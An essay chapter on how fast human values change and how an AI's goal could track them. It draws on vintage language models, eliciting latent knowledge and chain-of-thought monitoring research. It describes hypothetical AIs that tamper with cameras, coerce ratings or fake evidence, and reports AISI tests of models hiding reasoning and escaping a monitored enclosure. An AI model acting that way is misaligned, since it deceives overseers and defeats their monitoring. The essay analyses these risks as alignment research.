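The choice between the ambitious Derek and the unhappy poet would matter less if people's values hardly changed while an AI was acting on them. How fast values change is partly an empirical question. Nobody can interview the people of an AI-free world, but people of earlier periods left a lot of writing, and researchers have trained language models on it. Such a model learns to predict how a passage will continue, so it can answer new questions roughly as writers of the time might have. If its answers soon become useless, that is some evidence of how quickly a fixed viewpoint becomes outdated.

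### Nine centuries of values

For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. They started with two sizes of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and trained a copy of each size on each century's writing, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing eighteen models. They also used about 3,000 questions and answers, chosen to suit any period and any set of values, to train the models to follow instructions.

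They then put 5,104 questions to each model. One asks whether a student who missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy, and another asks how to interpret a new discovery about the origin of the universe. The answers give each model a list of 19 numbers, *φ*, and the similarity of models *A* and *B* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

sim(*A*, *B*) = *φ*(*A*) · *φ*(*B*) / (|*φ*(*A*)| |*φ*(*B*)|)

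Identical lists score 1. Worldviews from centuries further apart were generally less alike, but answers about basic moral concerns such as loyalty stayed similar throughout. Taken at face value, this suggests that a verdict based on basic moral commitments could stay relevant for centuries, while one that depends on a picture of the world would lose its relevance sooner.

However, all eighteen models began as Llama 3, so the stability may come from the modern model they share. When asked about God and the King, the thirteenth-century model replied that in many monarchies "the King is often considered to be appointed by God". The answer sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a subject of Henry III. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens,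 2025) found a similar weakness in style. Further training on period prose made a modern model convincing enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell its output from real historical text.

*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach et al., 2023) found that, in English texts, words for moral concern became more closely associated with words for all three over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

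### Following, predicting and evolving together

Qiu and colleagues also used their models to test whether an AI can keep up with changing values. The century models stand in for the humans, one century at a time. In the first task, the AI must match the values of the current century. The second task also rewards values that resemble those of later centuries. In the third, the AI also influences the humans. At each step of this task, the researchers train the human model on the answers of the next century's model and then on the AI's answers, and check how closely its values resemble those of later centuries.

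The simplest method trains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. Two other methods project the trend in past preferences one or two centuries ahead and train the AI on the projection. The projection estimates what people would have come to value without the AI, so it has the same purpose as the natural shifts reward. The scores below are for one common training method, with each century's training building on the last. Higher scores are better, but the three tasks use different scales.

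| How the AI learns | Following | Predicting | Evolving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| From current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| From a projection one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| From a projection two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Copying the present beat both projections, even at predicting the future. The longer projection did best only when the AI could influence the humans, and that lead is doubtful because copying the present scored 38.65 with a different training method. That method was less stable, and one version of it scored only 0.58 at following. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

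The experiment provides little evidence about the harm staleness does, because every method receives new preferences each century. An AI that stopped learning in the thirteenth century would have been a useful comparison. The last two tasks also use actual history as the standard for how values should change, although values might change differently in an AI-free world. A projection can only extrapolate from people's answers to questions they have already considered. Qiu and colleagues regard new moral concepts as a basic difficulty for their approach, since such concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress.

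### Models that stop reading at a certain date

A cleaner way to get an old viewpoint is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can make a modern model forget what happened later, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't un-know the war that followed. They instead built Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cut-off dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe another model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a third in *Introducing talkie*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces similar models for Polish and gives the sizes of Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM.

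| Model | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |

According to a project description quoted in the online discussion *On what data is it trained?*, the 1913 version of Ranke-4B answers a question about the gravest dangers to peace with tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany. That was a good answer for 1914 but would have been little help to anyone worried about nuclear war in 1962.

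To measure how foreign the future is to such a model, researchers give it descriptions of events and calculate

surprise = −log₂ *P*(description) / length in bytes,

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the text. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that several models' surprise began to rise around their own cut-off dates. A modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat, which is an important check because some periods may simply be harder to describe in predictable words. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which builds a date-limited model of classical Chinese, also stresses the need for such a comparison.

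This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of how fast advice goes stale, and it suggests decades rather than centuries. But it measures surprise at events, which depends partly on new names and vocabulary. A person from 1930 might find the moon landing astonishing and still give sensible advice about it after a short explanation. The levelling off after the 1960s doesn't mean that advice stops getting worse then, because there is a limit to how high measured surprise can go for a sentence of ordinary English.

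A model with a historical cut-off can also answer as if from different years before it. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie, when asked for the current American president, might name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another time, it answered that the president was Buchanan and that people expected Lincoln to succeed him, which was true in 1860. TypewriterLM's training text goes back to 1700 and comes mostly from the nineteenth century, so its viewpoint mixes many periods, none later than 1913.

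### Did the model reason or remember?

To find out whether people from 1913 could have worked out later moral views for themselves, we might ask TypewriterLM whether the law should forbid racial discrimination by employers. A yes could be an impressive piece of moral reasoning, but it could also reflect later knowledge, because Luo and colleagues found that the model had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. They traced the leak to a long-running series that started before 1913. The library catalogue dated the series by its first year, so later volumes got past the date filter.

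Such leaks are rare where researchers can count them. By a lenient standard, the conversational version of talkie could explain 53.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it. The version of TypewriterLM that did best on events before its cut-off could explain 20.5% of them and 0.3% of later ones. Talkie's answers nevertheless show knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values are harder to detect than later facts. A mention of the United Nations plainly comes from text written after 1930, but a tolerant opinion could have come from a writer of any period.

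Modern attitudes can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had a modern AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie picked up the modern habit of answering in lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each training answer to common function words and words from the old passage it was based on. This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern AI still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

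A "no" from TypewriterLM would be just as hard to interpret, because the model may be bad at reasoning. It gets 43.3% on a set of easy school science questions, while a modern model with slightly more than half as many parameters gets 77.4%. The quality of the training text is part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human transcriptions.

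Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, so little of it was written by people who never published a book. A language model also mostly continues text as its writers would have, without first spending years questioning their assumptions or arguing with people who disagree. At best, these models approximate the opinions that deliberators would hold at the start of a long reflection, and they are much weaker evidence of the verdict deliberators would reach at the end.

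### Research from a world where advanced AI never arrived

The same kind of prediction could produce a verdict from a world that never existed. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine a very capable model that only predicts what text or other data would appear under given conditions. They propose using it to predict what human researchers would write about making AI safe in a world without powerful AI. Those researchers are the deliberators, and their research is the verdict.

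The human authors matter because a prediction can be dangerous even if the model has no bad intentions. If the model predicts that a hostile AI wrote a paper, an accurate prediction of the paper would include whatever the AI put in to manipulate its readers. The model becomes more likely to predict an AI author as users ask for better work. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a machine. Similarly, if a user asks for a complete solution to AI safety dated next year, the model may predict that its most likely author is an AI.

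So the user describes a world in which AI is less likely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips or because investors have lost interest in AI. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time.

The first difficulty is that users can only supply observations, such as news reports of a disaster, and the model has to infer what probably caused them. In one of the paper's examples, the model is told that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little other information about Hubinger, it may infer that the move was to be near family. If it also has the information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer an earthquake instead.

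One possible explanation is that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the evidence. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to such an AI at the outset, and *p* the probability that ordinary history would produce the observations. If the hidden AI would be sure to fake whatever the user asks for, then

*P*(hidden AI | observations) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*).

Suppose *q* is one in a thousand. Observations with a one in a hundred chance of arising normally raise the probability of a hidden AI to about 9%, and observations with a one in a hundred thousand chance raise it to 99%. A very thorough account of a world without AI can therefore lead the model to assign a high probability to the account being an AI's work.

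This also rules out Cindy's method of extending her day. A user might take a year of predicted research and ask for another year that builds on it, but a world where a year's research appears overnight is even less likely. QACI avoids this problem by replacing Cindy's file directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest running many separate predictions, each of a fairly likely world, but that only works for research that divides into independent pieces.

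The second difficulty is that whatever kept AI away would also have changed the researchers. Hubinger and colleagues mainly discuss the danger of hidden AIs, but this problem follows from the same reasoning. If governments had banned advanced AI and enforced the ban for thirty years, the researchers might sensibly recommend keeping the ban, but that would not help people who already have the systems. After a nuclear war, those still studying AI safety would be an unusual group of survivors with other urgent problems. If AI had advanced slowly because the known methods stopped working, the researchers would be studying a technology that behaves differently from ours.

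Users could choose the least disruptive explanation and describe it in detail, but every added detail makes the whole description less likely, which lowers *p* and makes a hidden AI more plausible. A vague description leaves the model to choose the explanation, and therefore the kind of people who do the research.

Even if the researchers were just like ours, they wouldn't have the systems that their work is supposed to make safe. Levine and colleagues trained a model and read its answers, which is how they found that AI feedback had taught it to write in lists. Researchers without such a model might have guessed that feedback would affect its style, but they couldn't have checked which habits it picked up. The same would be true of more dangerous habits. The researchers' work would be less useful the more it depended on how a particular system behaves, rather than on mathematics or general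 argument.

One compromise is to imagine a world where AI arrives later or stops just short of the dangerous level, so that the researchers could experiment on weaker systems. But the behavior that matters may appear only in stronger systems, and the closer the imagined world comes to having them, the more likely it is that one of those systems wrote the research.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider training the model only on text from the past, which would lower *q*. Talkie, with a cut-off of 1930, is an extreme example. It would be unlikely to infer that a hidden superintelligence exists, but its training text contains almost nothing about computers. A later cut-off would add relevant information, but also more reason for suspicion. Alternatively, users could train a model on recent text and ask about a past that didn't happen, such as a nuclear war in 2020. The training text would include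 evidence that there was no such war, so the model might treat the request as fiction or as a sign of manipulation.

### People who were ahead of their time

None of this proves that an old viewpoint cannot change. Talkie's training text came from before digital computers, yet it can sometimes write new Python programs after seeing a few examples, which is a small sign of flexibility. In one case, the prompt included a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and all its correct programs were about this simple.

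People have gone much further on moral questions. *The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) describes how Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, gave the first known outright condemnation of slavery in 379. Gregory argued that human beings are made in God's image, so nobody has the authority to buy or sell them. He needed no discovery that the people around him lacked. If designers had taken their snapshot in 379, its deliberators could in principle have reached a view most people now share.

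It is less clear that they would have done so. Gregory's contemporaries almost entirely ignored the argument. A generation later, Augustine still treated slavery as part of the divine order, and Nielsen estimates that it took another 1,200 years or so for others to rediscover the idea. A vote in 379 would have gone against Gregory, and a language model trained on the writing of the time would rarely have produced his opinion. A long deliberation might have given the argument a fairer hearing, since the deliberators would have had time to examine it and perhaps no slaves to lose. But someone would still have had to think of it, and Nielsen stresses that new moral ideas often have to be invented rather than simply chosen from a list. We also single out Gregory because we know how the argument ended, whereas deliberators in 379 would have had to recognise him among everyone else with unusual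 opinions.

Nielsen's other main example depended much more on new facts. People first considered giving a kidney to a stranger in the late 1950s, soon after the first successful transplants. For years, the recipient's body was likely to reject a stranger's kidney, and the operation was hard on donors. As late as 1971, a psychiatric paper described such gifts as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". Then surgeons developed an operation that was easier on donors. Joyce Roush, an American nurse, heard about it in 1998 and gave a kidney to a stranger the following year. In 2003, the businessman Zell Kravinsky read that about one donor in 4,000 died, and argued that refusing to donate meant valuing one's own life at 4,000 times a stranger's.

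Thoughtful people in 1930 might well have approved of taking a small risk to save a stranger, but they couldn't have known that people would one day be able to do so by donating a kidney, or how risky it would be. The question of copied minds is more like the question of kidney donation than that of slavery. Deliberators who lived before the first mind was copied could work out a good deal about what people owe to one another, but they would still need someone to tell them what the copies are like.

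## Delegates who learn about other worlds from the AI's answers

An AI that had observed the copied minds for twenty years could tell the deliberators what the copies are like, if its answers were true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, studies how to train a model to give true answers to questions that its trainers can't check. An appendix sketches how designers could build a goal for a powerful AI from such answers.

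The people whose opinions define this goal live in possible futures where the AI exists and looks after them, not in an AI-free world, so they keep up with events in a way Cindy can't. The AI can also influence them, and much of the appendix is about removing its reasons to do so.

### Answers that nobody can check

The main example is an AI that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the vault would show after a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they rate highest. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture could get a top rating. The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict the video. If people could ask whether the diamond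 was still there and get a true answer, they would reject the plan.

An obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope it stays truthful in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the people who prepare the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the direct translator.

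Christiano and colleagues want true answers only to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows the facts. They imagine an AI whose model of flu includes viruses, while the people around it blame bad air, which they call miasma. The AI doesn't have to explain viruses to answer questions about miasma. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, it should answer that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that people use the word to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests one by one instead, it should answer that there was no miasma.

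Such answers would give people in year 0 only part of what they need to judge the copied minds. The AI could tell them that a computer is running and that a voice from it asks not to be turned off, but not whether stopping the program kills anyone, because they have no settled idea of what it would mean for a program's end to be a death. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit and leave such questions to people who have had time to develop the concepts.

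### A chain of trusted selves

Suppose the AI works for a woman called Nadia. She has to judge only the next 24 hours, not how good the distant future would be. In particular, she has to judge which possible version of herself she would most like to put in charge tomorrow.

Each plan the AI considers leads to a different version of Nadia tomorrow. In one plan the AI locks the front door overnight, and in another it doesn't. By questioning the AI, today's Nadia might learn that one future Nadia has eaten and the other has missed a meal, and she would probably prefer to hand her decisions to the first. She can also choose somebody else, such as when she is about to die or thinks another person would be wiser. The person she picks, *H*₁, picks a successor, *H*₂, who picks *H*₃, and so on. Nadia can make the first choice herself, but the AI has to predict all the others.

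To put this in symbols, let *C* be all the people in the futures that the AI is considering, and let *T*ₕ(*x*) be how far person *h* would trust person *x* to decide. Then

*H*ₙ₊₁ = the *x* in *C* with the highest *T*_*H*ₙ(*x*).

After a very large number of steps, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate, *H*_limit, would like most. This is a simplification. The AI can't be sure which tomorrow will follow from an action, so delegates would have to choose between probability distributions over successors. They would also rate what happens in the world along the way.

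With daily steps, the chain reaches year 20 after about 7,300 choices. By then the delegates may have spent years living alongside copied minds, so they can judge whether to switch one off using concepts that Nadia lacks. Nobody in the chain has to trust a stranger, which makes it easier to accept than asking Mara to obey an adviser who has lived several whole lives. But as with Railton's series of small changes, the order may matter, because a different sequence of days could lead to a different *H*_limit.

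Small mistakes could also accumulate. If each choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreparably wrong, a chain of 7,300 choices would avoid such a mistake only about 48% of the time. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since what they do each day affects who they become, and that delegates can be as cautious about change as people are now. But people don't ordinarily choose their tomorrow by searching a huge number of possibilities for the most appealing one. Such a search may select the person whose faults are best hidden. A footnote to the appendix acknowledges that a chosen delegate might be unusually likely to choose badly, so it suggests delegating to a range of people.

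The AI can predict that future people will be unhappy if they end up powerless, without needing to predict *H*_limit's opinions in detail. It therefore has a reason to keep them safe and gather resources for whatever they eventually decide to do. This assumes that it can do both at once, and that people are content for AI systems to look after basic needs while humanity decides.

### Judges who live in another future

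Christiano and colleagues describe an AI called Cakey, whose training rewards it for baking delicious cakes. People score each cake from 1 to 10. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. If an AI chose between futures by asking the people in each one how well things had gone, it would choose Cakey's future. An AI could have the same incentive to manipulate people's answers without a coup. Helping people may require the AI to make money in a competitive economy, but persuading them to be delighted with whatever it has achieved could be much easier.

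The appendix therefore keeps the person who evaluates a future apart from the people who live in it. The future *w*ₐ that follows from action *a* gets the score *J*_*b*(*w*ₐ), where *J*_*b* is the standard of somebody from a different future, *b*. *J*₀(*w*ₐ) has the same separation, but here the judge comes from a world where the AI is active. Christiano and colleagues present this approach as a special case of an earlier proposal by Everitt.

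The judge learns about the other future by questioning the AI. A judge of Cakey's world could ask whether people are free to give a cake a 3, and what happened to the last person who did. The judge chooses the subjects of this briefing, but the AI may still have some choice over which truths to include in each answer. This depends on the AI being a direct translator. A human simulator would tell the judge whatever people would believe after watching a recording of Cakey's happy customers.

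Separating the two people brings back Derek's problem, because the judge may want different things from anyone in the world being judged. Christiano and colleagues list this among several serious complications, but think the basic idea can probably work. The judge also lives with an AI, which is a second weakness. If the AI would push people towards the same opinion in every future it considers, moving the judge from one future to another doesn't help.

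### The paperclip advertisement

Some influence is too subtle for delegates to discover by asking the AI questions. In the appendix's example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist designs a ten-second advertisement. Someone like Nadia watches it, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. If she looked back, nothing would seem wrong. The AI's answers wouldn't help her either, because the advertisement works in a way she has no concepts for, and the AI may treat anything of that kind as chance.

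The defence relies on such influence being rare unless somebody selects for it. Before watching anything, Nadia could have seen any of a great many advertisements, and she has no strong preference between them. Nearly all the women she might become would think a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome. Only the one who saw that particular advertisement disagrees. So the AI should go by what the possible Nadias think on average:

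*V̄*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *V*ᵢ(*w*)

Here *V*ᵢ(*w*) is the score that Nadia would give to world *w* after seeing advertisement *i*, and *N* is the number of advertisements. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements and scores run from 0 to 1. If 999 versions of Nadia give the paperclip world 0.1 and the convert gives it 1, the average is 0.1009. Averaging limits the effect of the manipulation to 0.0009, even if nobody discovers how it worked.

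The limit on scores matters in this illustration because without it the convert could give a score of a million and outvote everyone else, as influenced Bob did. The appendix doesn't settle how to combine the opinions, and it says that making the idea exact will probably involve many complications.

Averaging over the AI's own options isn't enough when someone else is manipulating Nadia. If a rival's AI chose the advertisement, Nadia sees it whatever her own AI does. Her AI must then consider what the rival might have done differently, which is hard if the rival is equally clever. Nadia's AI may only be able to reason in general terms that a rival exists and wants paperclips. Christiano and colleagues hope this reasoning will be enough to estimate what Nadia would otherwise have thought, but call this far from certain. They also say that questions about counterfactuals may remain open even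 if models answer truthfully.

This also explains why they don't ask what would have happened by default. Other people's AI systems might already be manipulating Nadia in the default history, and the world without the AI has the same problem.

The researcher Wei Dai discussed this part of the appendix in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that announced the work. Christiano admitted that the method fails with only two manipulators if the AI varies one decision at a time. If one manipulator fails to convert Nadia, the other succeeds, so she always ends up loving paperclips. The AI has to imagine both acting differently at once.

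Dai then asked why the method wouldn't also filter out good arguments, such as one from a friend. Christiano agreed that it would, because it removes anything in Nadia's surroundings that greatly changes her values, unless she specifically wants it. She can ask for food because she can tell food from a random arrangement of atoms. If she can't tell whether her friend is helping or manipulating her, Christiano wrote, "you're on your own". People in this position could think separately until they were wise enough to judge one another, talk only to those they trust, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers. Dai had understood the appendix to promise more, and suggested that it state this limit.

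The concession matters for relevance. In 379, an average over all the conversations a person might have had would have almost erased the effect of meeting Gregory of Nyssa. Averaging could also erase the effect of talking to the copied minds. Suppose most people give them little thought, but the few who talk to one for an hour come away convinced that it can suffer. The averaging method cannot distinguish that hour from the paperclip advertisement, so the AI would discard the opinions of the only people who had met a copy. Nadia could prevent this by asking in advance to hear from anyone her decisions might harm, but only if it occurred to her that this could include a program.

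### When the unusual case is the sane one

Christiano and colleagues give their own counterexample to averaging. Suppose slight changes in the air people breathe do no obvious harm at first but very gradually derail their thinking. By the time the effects are large, the people's concerns are so remote from present ones that an observer can't tell anything has gone wrong.

The AI now imagines many possible atmospheres. In nearly all of them, people eventually lose their reason, and only the ordinary mixture of gases keeps them sane. If 99 atmospheres out of 100 lead to the same deranged conclusion, averaging will favour that conclusion and discount the sane people's view as if an advertiser had manipulated them. As before, one version of a person disagrees with the rest, and the pattern of agreement doesn't show whether that version has been manipulated or is the only one who can still think.

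Their remedy is to treat the average as a presumption that other arguments can overturn. One such argument is that the unusual case is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. The AI wouldn't have to understand why a different atmosphere causes trouble. It could try to keep people in familiar conditions where possible, shield them from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to make changes slowly. Christiano and colleagues think slow, simple caution would be good enough because the air isn't an intelligent opponent working against it. They regard the problem as one humanity will face whenever technology changes its surroundings quickly, not as a failure of alignment.

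Favoring familiar conditions seems right for air, where people have a long record of what is normal. The rule is harder to apply to new kinds of life. No environment has kept copied minds sane for thousands of years. The nearest equivalent to normal air might be a faithful simulation of the life a mind had before it was copied, but copies may reasonably not want to spend centuries in one. The rule also gives more weight to people who have avoided the copies than to people who live among them, which brings back some of the staleness that the chain of delegates was supposed to remove.

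### Dai's questions and Christiano's replies

Dai also asked what was wrong with the 2012 proposal, in which a simulated person thinks for practically unlimited time and returns a number. Christiano's main answer was a worry Dai had raised when the proposal was new, that an AI might be capable of gaining power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The simulated people would also be so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

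The new version relies on questions that a capable AI should find easier. The AI has to make simple predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would need anyway. The delegates lead ordinary lives under the AI's protection, though they can hand a question to some more exotic process. Ideally, nothing about their situation would suggest to them that they were hypothetical people responsible for defining an AI's goal, whereas the simulated person of 2012 would soon have noticed this.

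Dai doubted that the predictions would be so easy. Each delegate picks a favourite from many possible futures, so the chain may reach a world that the AI considers very improbable. If each day's favourite had a 50% chance of happening, the probability of the whole sequence would be less than one in a billion after 30 days. Any detailed account of a month is improbable in advance, but an AI can still predict what people would do in that month if it resembles the months they have known. Dai worried that the improbable worlds might also be strange, and an AI can be good at pursuing power without understanding people in worlds it never expects to see.

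Christiano replied that the delegates should be very similar to the people who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. Very alien delegates would be hard to predict, might behave oddly, and would be harder to satisfy by simple means such as following their instructions. The aim is sensible, but the rule for choosing delegates doesn't guarantee it, because Nadia picks whoever she trusts most, and that person could live in an unlikely world.

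Dai's second question was how anyone would get a useful opinion from *H*_limit, who is thinking about their own life and problems. The AI could imagine making a copy of *H*_limit, placing it in a virtual room, explaining Nadia's situation and asking for advice. But the copy would know that it wasn't in the real world, which was one of the things the new version was meant to avoid.

Christiano answered that nobody should have to explain Nadia's situation to the delegates. Each delegate says only what they want their own future to look like, much as they would when giving their AI its next instructions. The AI, still in the present, predicts whether it could give them that future. If it couldn't, perhaps because it had gathered too few resources earlier, it considers a different plan. The delegates don't know this is about to happen, so they never have to rate their whole situation.

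Christiano then conceded that the strong form of this idea probably fails, because the delegates may become wiser and notice that something in their past went wrong. Suppose Nadia in year 20 realises that her AI made a terrible decision in year 3. The AI is actually in year 0 and is only predicting her. If she reports the mistake, the AI will choose another plan and she will never exist, so she may prefer to say she is happy with everything.

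More generally, delegates might look for signs that a possible future is theirs and favour it because it is. Whatever the AI did, the people who resulted would then approve, so it would have no reason to gather resources for them. Christiano saw no way to restore that reason without giving up the separation between judge and judged that removed the incentive to manipulate people. Christiano thought a delegate's regret about humanity's early deliberation would be a problem for any approach, but selfish approval of the AI's early conduct seemed more distinctive to this one.

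Christiano still thought many alternatives were worse off. He argued that in any design that separates the judges from what they judge, overseers might rate their own world far above others, and that proposals that seemed to avoid this problem did so only by being vague about what "values" means. The point about vagueness has some force, but it doesn't repair the scheme. The 2012 design raised the same worry about selfish judges. Delegates with ordinary lives are easier to predict, but they may want to protect those lives.

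### How far models answer truthfully now

The scheme needs true answers in exactly the cases where people can't check them. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions to this problem, the Alignment Research Center wrote that every training method it had thought of could fail in some conceivable case. The contest ran in early 2022 and, according to the Center's *ELK prize results*, drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The organisers had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

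One winning idea starts from a thief who covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The thief puts the screen up faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. A direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. But a predictor might store its information as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a tiny change that reversed the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump as well.

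Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more generally, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They used the kind of causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. An agent that gives its best estimate and an agent that gives the answer the developers would accept can behave identically throughout training, and feedback on behaviour then gives no reason to prefer the honest one.

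The theorem shows that success can't be guaranteed, but it may still be possible. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can reward honest answers under some conditions, and their result doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. There is some reason to hope that such methods could work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that track truth without labelling any answers as true. A model therefore often has the relevant information before it reliably gives it in an answer. The paper proposes telling a model during training how good the current oversight is, from poor to good, and then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might not extend the pattern correctly to an evaluator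 better than any it had met, much as the reporter might not stay truthful about a plan that fools people.

Christiano and colleagues suggested a rougher method for developers who need one immediately. Developers could train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to report tampering that people wouldn't report themselves, so even one report deserves attention. The method fails if all the reporters are human simulators, or if training rewards any of them for sounding alarming.

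Omissions are a separate difficulty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests ways to draw out facts that language models withhold, for instance by instructing the model to be completely honest. A grader with a list of true facts records whether each answer includes a fact, omits it or contradicts it, and only a contradiction counts as a lie. The test is useful because the models really do withhold facts, but it works only where researchers already know those facts, and nobody has a list of facts about a future that hasn't happened.

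People can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended doing this to catch intentions to misbehave, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may not stay useful. The written reasoning might reveal a human simulator if it includes what the questioner is likely to believe.

By December 2026, this opportunity was already shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to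 catch* (2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports some of AISI's results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

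In another test, models tried to get out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor tracked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor also detected nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

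These experiments measured what models can do when instructed, and 凤凰网 points out that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. But the ability to work without notes is already a problem for the chain of delegates. Predicting what Nadia would believe about a possible tomorrow may take much less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could do it without writing anything down. Someone who read its notes would then find no sign that its answer described her beliefs rather than the world.

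## How truthful briefings can still steer a verdict

Even if developers overcame this problem and everything the AI said about the copied minds was true, the AI could still steer the verdict of people in an AI-free world by choosing what went into their briefing.

### A prosecutor who never lies

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far an honest party can steer a perfectly rational person who knows what that party wants. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both start with the belief that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge minds convicting the innocent exactly as much as acquitting the guilty, and so convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% the judge could go either way, and the model gives the tie to the prosecutor.)

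The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full result. If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with something in between, a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones:

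*P*(flag) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

*P*(guilty | flag) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A flag raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50%, so the judge convicts every flagged defendant, which is 60% of all defendants. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, but still has no better option than to convict those flagged.

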